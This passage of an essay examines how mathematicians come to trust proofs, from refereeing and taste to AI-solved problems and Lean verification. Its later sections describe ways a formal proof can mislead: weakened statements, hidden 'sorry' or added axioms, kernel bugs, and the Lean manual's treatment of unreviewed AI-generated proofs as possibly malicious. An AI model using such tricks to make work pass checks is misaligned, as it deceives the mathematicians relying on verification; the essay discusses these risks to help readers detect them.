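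For those 21 years, the proof of the announced theorem was missing a piece, as mathematicians who knew the literature well were aware, though the theorem held up. No referee had read the whole proof, and Granville says that only a few people seemed confident even of the overall plan. Aschbacher has said that he sometimes believed the proof was complete and sometimes did not, but was always certain it contained minor errors.

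Vladimir Voevodsky's mistakes were harder to see because his proofs had no visibly missing case. Each section of his papers looked like correct work, and he was one of the most admired mathematicians of his generation. A paper he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov in 1989 and published in 1991 claimed a false theorem. Carlos Simpson found a counterexample and told Kapranov. According to Granville, Voevodsky took fifteen years to acknowledge the mistake after learning of it, because he cared more about finding where his intuition had gone wrong than about a detail he might have been able to correct. Fukui adds that Voevodsky also found a false key lemma in another of his important papers, years after it had appeared. These discoveries led to his complaint about trusted authors, and he spent his last years developing foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

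### What makes a proof reliable?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. A proof gives little certainty when it first appears. Other mathematicians then read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it, and they gain confidence in the theorem if it survives. The three made this argument to oppose attempts to prove computer programs correct by formal derivation. They thought such proofs were too long and tedious for anyone to discuss or reuse, and so would never earn the same confidence.

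Perelman's case fits this account well, because his proof gained acceptance through other people reading and rewriting it, for which a journal would normally get the credit. Mochizuki's case fits too, since referees approved his papers but too few outsiders could simplify or use the argument for confidence to spread. The Italian school is harder to explain, because its theorems had readers, teachers and users, and some were still false. The social process explains why people believe a theorem, but it can justify their belief only if some of those people are likely to notice an error. The account's pessimism about formal derivation also looks dated after November 2026, when mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by computer before anyone had written it out for human readers.

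In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn compared speculative mathematics with theoretical physics. Physicists can speculate freely because experimenters will test their ideas, but in mathematics the test has to be rigorous proof. Jaffe and Quinn worried that if the first person to announce a theorem takes all the credit, others have little reason to do the laborious work of proving it. They also worried that newcomers can't tell which results they can safely build on. They therefore wanted authors to label speculative results as such, and wanted a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof.

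The Italian school, which they cited themselves, is the best example in support of their proposal. A label on Severi's presumption would have warned readers that it was unproved. But authors can label only what they know to be speculative. Voevodsky believed that he had proved his theorem, Mochizuki still believes that he has proved his, and the leaders of the classification called their proof complete when it was not. All of them would have wrongly labeled their work as proved.

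Labelling could also discourage useful mistakes. Weatherall and Wolfson point out that Poincaré's founding papers were full of errors, which he tried to fix in five supplements without fully succeeding. His false claim about spheres nevertheless led to a century of important work, including Perelman's. They give a similar account of Solomon Lefschetz, who, mathematicians joked, never stated a false theorem or gave a correct proof. Jaffe and Quinn could reply that they never proposed to suppress such work, but Michael Atiyah, one of many mathematicians who responded to them, objected to their authoritarian tone.

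Jaffe and Quinn had named William Thurston among those who announced major theorems without publishing full proofs. He disputed their account of what mathematicians produce in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), arguing that mathematicians find ways for people to understand mathematics and that theorems are only part of this. He cited the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem as evidence. He thought people still wanted to know why the theorem was true, even though few seriously doubted it. He also argued that rewarding people mainly for theorems slows progress, because it undervalues those who help others to understand.

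Thurston's second claim is that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians share ways of thinking about ideas, and less because they check proofs formally. His reason is that people who understand a subject can tell when a result doesn't fit, even if they haven't checked every line. Perelman's proof supports this claim, since its readers came to understand his methods as well as judge them. The classification supports it less, since mathematicians use it with confidence although hardly anyone understands the whole proof. The hardest case for Thurston is Voevodsky, who understood his subject as deeply as anyone and was slow to believe a correct counterexample because of that understanding.

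Weatherall and Wolfson extend Thurston's argument, maintaining that a proof's value does not depend on whether anyone could formalize it. As evidence, they say that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the argument. Project LANA is an attempt to settle one this way. It hasn't produced a verdict, but trying to write the argument in Lean turned a dispute about unreadable papers into one precise equation that somebody has to prove. Formalization can thus help people understand a proof as well as check it.

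Granville argues that mathematicians accept a proof when it is robust, meaning that its plan makes sense to informed readers and they would expect to repair any faulty step without abandoning the plan. Mathematicians tolerate so much unchecked detail because they know from experience which techniques usually work. They also fix small errors in their own arguments all the time, so they assume that other people's small errors are fixable too. Since nobody traces a proof back to the axioms, the plan matters more to most readers than the details do.

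The classification is his kind of proof because its contributors could replace parts as they went along. So is the proof of the Bloch–Kato conjecture, a deep statement linking algebra and number theory, for which Voevodsky proposed a plan in 1996. Other mathematicians had to replace some parts of the plan, but they completed the proof in 2011. The same idea explains why mathematicians kept working on the four-colour theorem after Appel and Haken, whose program had to deal with 1,478 configurations and whose method had 487 steps that were hard to verify. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues kept the overall plan but reduced it to 633 configurations and 32 steps. Granville estimates that a strong mathematician in the area could check the 32 steps in a day or two.

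Nobody can measure a proof's robustness in advance. Mochizuki also called his proof robust when he adjusted it to escape Dimitrov's counterexamples. Supporters of Wiles's proof and of Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem had reason to expect that any problem could be repaired. Wiles's plan still worked after a gap was found, but Simpson's counterexample showed that Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem was false. Granville admits that mathematicians take a risk when they accept proofs on the grounds of robustness, but he sees no obvious alternative.

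### When community checking works

Granville took part in an episode that shows what it takes to catch an error. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced that for any fraction of the average gap between neighbouring primes, however small, infinitely many gaps are smaller. Their preprint gave the new part of the argument in full but only sketched some technical lemmas. Experts believed these lemmas because they resembled known results, and prominent mathematicians praised the breakthrough to the press.

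Granville and others asked Goldston and Yıldırım for more detail on two of the lemmas. They replied that they were having trouble with one but expected to sort it out soon. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan carried the method further and were surprised to deduce that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 16. This was close to the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, and it seemed too good to be true. They traced their steps back to the troublesome lemma and found a counterexample in high dimensions, although the lemma holds in low ones.

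Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct argument with János Pintz. In 2013 Yitang Zhang built on that work to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and others have since reduced the distance to 246. Zhang was 57 and unknown, and Granville recalls that experts hesitated to start such a difficult manuscript. Once they did, they quickly recognized its importance. Zhang's case suggests that an unfamiliar author can win acceptance if the argument uses methods readers already know. Mochizuki was well known, but few readers could get far enough into his papers to judge them.

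An author's answers also help readers decide where to look for errors. After Goldston and Yıldırım's admission, their colleagues knew which lemma to suspect. In the Mochizuki dispute, questions led mainly to arguments about whether the questioner had understood the theory, at least until LANA began to write the questions down in a form both sides could work on.

Objections raised privately protect fewer mathematicians than public ones. Daniel Biss published several papers in leading journals in the early 2000s, including one in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose main result was invalidated by a mistake in Proposition 4.5. Nikolai Mnëv, a mathematician in St Petersburg, found the mistake and quietly told Biss and other experts. Biss and colleagues tried to repair the argument but failed. After four years Mnëv posted his objections publicly, because he feared that others would build on the papers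 without knowing they might be wrong.

According to Granville, researchers usually find errors in important published results by applying them, as he and Soundararajan did, rather than by rereading the proofs. Errors are found this way only if somebody wants to use the result and is suspicious enough to investigate a strange consequence. Tait, for example, built on Kempe's four-colour argument without exposing its flaw. Granville guesses that the literature contains many more undiscovered errors.

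Applying a theorem also tests only whether it is true. Kempe's theorem was true, so no correct deduction from it could have led to a contradiction, however bad his proof was. Likewise, mathematicians can use the abc conjecture without learning whether Mochizuki's proof is sound. Somebody will still have to settle whether the step to Corollary 3.12 is valid to find that out.

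## Who decides which results matter?

Project LANA's members have spent well over a year on one step of Mochizuki's proof because the abc conjecture is famous. Few people would do that for a theorem they found dull. Mathematicians choose what to read, referee, publish and reward partly by taste, their shared judgement of which problems, results and arguments are important, deep or well made. Taste also affects rigor because it influences which claims they check, so an error in a paper that nobody finds interesting can remain uncorrected indefinitely.

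### Importance first, correctness second

A journal has to judge whether a paper is right and whether it matters. Since the early 2000s, the leading mathematics journals have first asked senior mathematicians for quick opinions on a paper's importance, and have looked for a referee only if those opinions are favourable. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) examines this practice using 120 written opinions and the same interviews as the refereeing study. Editors ask whether the results would deserve a place in the journal, assuming that all the proofs are correct.

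One editor expected the expert to spend one to five minutes on a paper, and another thought half an hour was enough. The expert usually reads the introduction, skims the rest and replies informally. Some replies show that the expert already knew the work from a conference or had invited the author to give a talk. One expert wrote, "I have heard this kid lecture several times on the paper."

Journals adopted the system because submissions had grown much faster than the supply of experts. Previously an author might wait months or even years to learn that a paper was not interesting enough. One editor said most rejected papers fail for this reason, not because of mistakes. Senior mathematicians were also getting more requests than they could handle. One now refuses to referee but will still give a quick opinion. These experts can also suggest younger mathematicians to do the checking, often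 people an editor from another specialty doesn't know.

At *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that covers all the sciences, referees judge only whether the research is sound, and readers decide later what is important. Mathematicians judge importance first because checking correctness takes them so long. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and publishes 100, and checking a paper takes ten hours. Refereeing everything would take 10,000 hours. If experts first spend half an hour on each paper and pass 125 to referees, the total falls to 1,750 hours. Editors at some journals told Greiffenhagen that they accept 80 to 90 per cent of the papers that pass the first stage. Other journals accept fewer than half, because their referees judge importance again.

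In this example, however, the journal turns away 875 papers without anyone checking a proof. A rejection at this stage isn't evidence of a mistake, and the author seldom gets a useful explanation. One editor said that authors sometimes ask how a journal can reject a paper without a report, and that "there is nothing for me to give." Fast rejections also encourage authors to submit to top journals even when their chances are low, which leads to more requests for opinions; one mathematician received three during an hour-long interview.

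Authors without connections probably lose most from quick opinions. An expert who has heard an author speak can draw on more than the paper's introduction, but an author the expert doesn't know has to persuade them in a few minutes of reading. Only one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees wondered whether quick opinions increase bias towards authors who are senior, male, well published or at prestigious institutions, but the interviewees were mostly senior editors, who are unlikely to have suffered from such a bias. Another said that a certain group of mathematicians usually controls the top journals, and that papers solving that group's problems get in more easily.

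Fame doesn't guarantee approval. One expert wrote that some famous authors should find a more interesting application for their method. Outsiders can also succeed by settling a well-known question, as Yitang Zhang did with the gaps between primes, but they have a harder time if they must first persuade people that the question is worth asking.

These hasty judgements can affect an author for years. Experts often express them by naming journals, writing for example that a paper is a bit below the level of one journal but would suit another. University committees then use the journal's name to judge the author. One editor said that a paper in *Inventiones*, one of the most prestigious journals, "can change a career".

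### What mathematicians value besides truth

In *What is good mathematics?*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao lists more than a dozen meanings of "good mathematics". They include solving a problem, inventing a technique, building a theory, explaining a subject well and having a vision of where it should go. Tao considers rigor highly important but only one component of quality.

His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which states that if a set contains some fixed proportion of all the whole numbers, however small, it must contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975, but mathematicians kept looking for new proofs because they cared about more than whether the theorem was true. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg connected it to ergodic theory, which studies how moving systems behave in the long run, and Timothy Gowers later found a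 proof that used Fourier analysis. Each proof explains the result in a different way.

Szemerédi's own proof also introduced a new way of dividing any large network into a limited number of parts whose connections look almost random. Researchers now use it throughout graph theory and computer science. The theorem was deep in the sense that it led to other hard results. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used it to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, although the primes are too sparse for the theorem to apply directly.

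Experts who judge a new paper can only guess what others will do with it, and some mathematicians suspect that they go by status instead. The mathematician David Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that hard theorems earn much more prestige than definitions or exposition. In one of Bessis's own papers, most of the effort went into getting the definitions right, and the rest then followed fairly naturally. It never got beyond a preprint, though other papers have cited it dozens of times.

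A mathematician writing in Boston Review is sceptical of "understanding", the word mathematicians often use for their goal. One year, nine out of ten of the writer's department's grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation had "understand" in the abstract. The word may describe a real aim, but if everybody uses it when applying for money, it can't help anyone tell a good project from a poor one. Greiffenhagen found that mathematicians distrust citation statistics but enjoy ranking journals, problems and one another. One department chair, for example, used to ask foreign speakers who the three best mathematicians in their country were.

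It is not clear how widely mathematicians share their tastes. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees saw an "extraordinary degree" of consensus about standards. But Thomas Bloom, who helped the research group Epoch AI choose open problems for testing AI systems, writes in its *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely, even among the people who chose the problems. He expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems were included.

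Both may be right, if mathematicians agree about how journals rank but disagree about which questions are interesting. In that case their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking measures quality, since they would also agree if they had all learned the same hierarchy. Later use of a result is better evidence of its quality. Computer scientists adopted Szemerédi's way of dividing networks because it helped them solve their own problems, not out of deference to another field.

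### Which problems AI systems have solved

People who want AI systems to do mathematics look for questions whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI selected open problems for which it could write a program to verify any solution. One is to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent and uses a proof checker to determine which solutions count. Such lists can include only questions with exact statements. This excludes questions like "What is the right way to define a space?", though mathematicians have transformed whole fields by answering them.

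Mathematicians might therefore start to choose problems because machines can solve them. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) fears that young researchers will do whatever work is easy to fund and measure, and that this work won't train their judgement. Collas cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

If this had already happened, one would expect AI systems to have solved many obscure problems and few prominent ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal Claude models.

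In a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), djbinder also counts 95 of the top 300 problems as resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven. At most 63 of the 95 can have been outside the top 100, just under a third of the remaining 200. The most prominent problems were therefore resolved at least as often as the others.

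Another suspicion is that AI systems mainly find counterexamples, but two counts don't support it. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 out of 372, for the results that OpenAI released in October. Counterexamples do suit computers, though, because one is enough to refute a general claim and a computer can search through candidates quickly, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Collas considers finding them the part of mathematics best suited to machines, and compares refuting a conjecture to pruning a branch, which doesn't show anyone where to look next.

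A counterexample can also lead to new results. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This was good mathematics by several of Tao's criteria, regardless of who produced it.

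Specialists have also recognized quality in later AI results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. Sauer was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

All this is strong evidence that AI systems have not been confined to easy or obscure problems, but weaker evidence about what mathematicians will work on next. A ranking by mentions reflects how much attention people paid to problems before AI could solve them, and it leaves out work that was never posed as a named problem, such as finding good definitions. AI companies also have an obvious reason to aim at problems that mathematicians already admire, and somebody will have to pose new ones when those run out.

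Bloom also runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, and he has had to work out what some of the vaguer ones should mean. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of mathematical knowledge. If AI systems solve the core too, mathematicians will need another way to find those limits.

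The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocked this objection by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, who had sent Hardy his identities uninvited. The joke is fair, since a result can be good even if nobody asked for it. But Hardy studied Ramanujan's work closely and brought him to Cambridge, and no expert can give hundreds of papers that much attention at once.

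### Does taste depend on looking for proofs?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines a library in which superintelligent AI systems have written down every possible proof, so that no visitor could ever add a new one. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would start work immediately, because their job is to understand things (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). He is less cheerful about the present, and worries that the profession's institutions are not adapting to what is coming. The library would hold far more than anyone could read, so its visitors would need taste in choosing what to study even more than mathematicians do now.

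Collas agrees that understanding is the real product of mathematics and calls theorems its "residue", but doubts that mathematicians could keep their taste without doing the research. Collas says that people know where to look because they understand a subject, which they learn to do by looking for themselves. If machines did all the looking and mathematicians only checked the output or labelled it as interesting, Collas expects that mathematicians would gradually lose the ability to label it well.

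Collas also thinks that a field can suffer when results come too fast, and gives an example from before AI. Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that others left the subject within a couple of years, though there was plenty still to discover. Collas quotes a 2026 lecture in which Tao gave a related warning that, without suitable changes in policy and culture, mathematics will pass from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Collas adds that results nobody has worked through will lead to little else. Aaronson makes the same point more hopefully, predicting that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, they would use them to do all sorts of new things.

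The quick opinions Greiffenhagen studied offer some support for Collas. One expert judged a theorem to be new partly because "I wasn't able to reprove it using tools familiar to me". Someone who had stopped proving theorems could not apply that test. The test also becomes harder to interpret if a machine can prove in an afternoon a theorem that a human expert cannot. Litt could reply that students have always acquired much of their taste by reading and talking, and there is no comparison group of mathematicians who only read proofs.

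AI systems may be able to acquire taste themselves. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) warns that people who think AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed. Models can learn a lot from the literature, because authors explain in their introductions why a result matters, and later authors show by their citations whether they agreed. Collas accepts that nothing known prevents a system from proposing its own definitions, but in August 2026 saw none that chose which definitions were worth making. Collas's main objection is that a model trained to rank ideas learns from judgements people have already made, while the value of an idea is shown by what people build on it later. Human experts have the same difficulty, as the history of Szemerédi's theorem shows, though they can revise their judgement as they work with an idea.

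ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used language models to rank problems by importance. Models from four families (OpenAI's, Claude, GLM and DeepSeek) compared pairs of problems from a pool of 1,273, and a statistical procedure turned their choices into a ranking. The criteria included how central a problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields and how famous it is. Leech and colleagues used the list to gauge OpenAI's October results, 90 of which concern problems in the top 500.

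A model could do well at this task by repeating what mathematicians have already called important. ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty in each rank by resampling the comparisons, which tests whether the models' choices are stable, not whether they are right. OpenAI's models also had full weight in a ranking that outsiders then used to grade OpenAI's results. However, the models were judging problems rather than solutions, which leaves little room for favouritism. In a stricter test, a model would rank papers written after its training, and researchers would check several years later which ones mathematicians had built on.

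Collas quotes a comparison of language models' own research ideas with human papers. It found that the models' ideas covered a narrower range and were disproportionately about bridging existing topics and combining methods. Such work can be valuable, as the unit distance result showed, but somebody also has to start new subjects.

Journals may begin to rely on models' judgement before anyone has tested it properly. Submissions to the arXiv doubled in some areas in less than a year, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), and the senior mathematicians who give quick opinions already had too many requests. Editors who asked a model for a first impression would save them time. A model trained on the leading journals would probably favour the subjects those journals already favour. Outsiders might therefore do no better than they do now, although the model could at least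 give them a reason when their papers are rejected.

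## What does a computer-checked proof guarantee?

A proof assistant applies fixed rules to decide whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so an unknown author gets the same verdict as a Fields medallist, whereas an editor who asks a language model about a paper gets an opinion. Somebody must first write the theorem and its proof in a computer language exact enough for a program to follow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes such a formal proof as one that goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in principle check one by hand, but it has far too many steps.

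### Inside a Lean file

Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces m and n, which can be any natural numbers. The second line gives two assumptions, labelled hm and hn. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so hm is the assumption that m is twice some number a, and hn is the same assumption about n. The third line gives the conclusion, that m + n is twice some number c. Everything up to := is the formal statement, and the proof begins at the word "by".

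The fourth and fifth lines take the particular numbers a and b from the assumptions. The last line uses a + b as the number c, and omega proves the remaining arithmetic, that m + n equals 2(a + b).

Omega is a tactic, a program that looks for a proof of a single step. Tactics can be complicated and may have bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. Each tactic has to write out its reasoning in full, and the kernel, a much smaller program, checks the result. The kernel would reject a faulty argument whether it came from omega or an AI system. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

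An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. This helps people plan a long proof and divide up the work, but the theorem remains unproved until someone replaces every "sorry" with a proof.

Any proof also must start from basic rules. Lean's come from type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 in response to a paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner showed that set theory and a close relative of Lean's type theory can each be encoded in the other, provided set theory includes some extra, very large infinite sets. Lean's rules are therefore probably about as safe as the foundations mathematicians already use.

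Besides these rules, Lean has three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, and authors can add others. An author could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Readers can check for this with a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on.

The list of axioms that Lean prints for a theorem can change even when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an article on a website written by AI models, describes a one-line theorem that kept the same meaning but depended on two axioms in one release of Lean and three in the next. In the later release, Lean used a different proof of a supporting fact from its library, and that proof relied on the axiom of choice.

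### From hand-written formal proofs to autoformalization

Mathematicians have often turned to proof assistants for arguments that nobody could check by reading. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a program, so a reader who followed every page still had to trust the program. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, starting from the shorter version by Robertson and his colleagues. Gonthier's proof covers the computations as well as the argument around them.

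Thomas Hales had a similar difficulty with the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of referees, who worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it.

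Hales then started the Flyspeck project to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof. The proof took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines, and the team had finished it by 2015. Hales next wanted to build a system that could interpret the statement of every new theorem in the serious pure mathematics journals. By 2017 he thought this was feasible, according to the slides *The rise of formalism in mathematics* by Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London. Statements are easier to formalize than proofs, but it is harder for a computer to catch a mistake in a statement.

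In the next well-known case, Scholze challenged Lean's users in December 2020 to verify the proof he doubted anyone else would check. They called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Within about six months, a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the part that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 it finished verifying the whole theorem, which showed that his proof was right. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* counts his request among the events that made 2021 a big year for Lean.

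Experts wrote nearly all of this code themselves. In 2026 AI systems took over much of the work through autoformalization, which means reading an ordinary paper and writing the formal statements and proofs. Early attempts were unreliable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks was full of errors. Four months later Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a swarm of its AI agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as Flyspeck. By November the company's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours.

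Also in November, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of the finite simple groups. Axiom reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, as Aschbacher had expected. The result also supports Granville's case for accepting robust proofs.

### Buzzard's four questions

The claim that a theorem "has been checked in Lean" can mean several things. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) proposes four questions that readers should ask about the code, particularly if AI wrote it.

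He begins with whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. His example is a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean's notation, with x, y and z for the three numbers, the wrong version and a corrected one look like this:

```
wrong:   ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
right:   ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x > 0 → y > 0 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, and each arrow can be read as "if the condition before it holds, then". Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. The wrong version is therefore false, because it covers the case where x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, and 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is grammatical.

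If a mistake in the formal statement makes a theorem false, the author will discover it when trying to finish the proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately constructed such a mistake in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a truncated difference of this kind, and the primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed six kernel checks. Of 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 and 3 gave the correct sum only for 6.

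Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. This is usually easy to check, but a large project may need a powerful computer that few people own.

The third is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. A file may display the right theorem while the code it depends on still contains a "sorry" or an extra axiom, or while an imported file has changed what one of the symbols means. For proofs that might be misleading, Lean's reference manual recommends the tool comparator. A person writes the intended statement separately, and comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.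 This precaution is sensible because a reader can't easily tell from the code what the system was trying to do.

Finally, Buzzard asks whether the code exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. A reader can guard against this by checking the proof with other kernels.

Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, although two files no longer compiled in the newest release and had to be repaired. AI agents then compared the website's claims with what the files proved and found thirteen claims that went too far. This is one website checking itself, but it shows that every kernel can accept a file while the text around the code is wrong. Buzzard found a similar gap in the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. By his count, the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI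 had never claimed that it did.

### How much people still have to read

The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification are both enormous, but they require people to check very different amounts. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state and uses only natural numbers, addition and powers. A mathematician who knows a little Lean can confirm in minutes that the theorem is stated correctly, without reading any of the 13 million lines that prove it.

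Compiling them was harder. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer where it could do no damage, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. An outsider could check this proof only because the company that produced it supplied the equipment.

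The classification takes much more than one line to state, because the formal statement has to define every group on the theorem's list, including the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no infinite family and are often very complicated. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the relevant library file draws on more than 250,000 lines in total. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought that by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

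This is less circular than it sounds, because a proof of the theorem would rule out some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition mistakenly described some other group instead of a sporadic group, the sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and nobody could prove it. A proof wouldn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If the definition included every group of a certain size, for example, the theorem would still be true but weaker than mathematicians think. Proving other known facts about each group, such as its exact number of elements, would help exclude such mistakes, as would having an expert read the 5,600 lines.

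For some famous open problems, checking the formal statement alone requires a lot of reading. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. A proof of this statement would settle the conjecture only if those definitions were correct.

### Mathlib and the AI-written libraries

The more a statement can use from a library that people already trust, the less there is to read. Most Lean projects use Mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines by more than 700 contributors. Experts review new material before it is added. The kernel checks the logic of the proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on whether definitions are correct, general and convenient to use.

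Definitions deserve this attention because the kernel can't detect a wrong one; it checks only that a definition makes sense in Lean's language. An error in a widely used definition therefore spreads to every theorem that depends on it, much as unsound foundations did in the Italian school of geometry. Over years of use, people have also proved the facts they expected to be true of Mathlib's definitions, and a surprising failure would have led someone to recheck the definition involved.

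The main drawback of human review is that it takes time. Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom built its proof in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. Tau Ceti is already larger than Mathlib. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Tau Ceti has more than 3 million lines and is growing fast, and that Lean users are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. No group of human reviewers could read that much, though they might manage to read the definitions that the most important statements depend on.

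Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. The seven co-authors support large-scale formalization but think that code nobody reuses is a waste of money. Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, the counterpart of the Kepler conjecture. A human team was already formalizing it when the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof with AI. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and continued with their own version, still with help from AI. The co-authors also expect Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value.

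They object to code that people can't build on, and they don't suggest that either proof is wrong. The objection is strongest for theorems like these, which nobody seriously doubted. But correctness alone is sometimes worth having. For example, in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal proof confirmed the result in November 2026.

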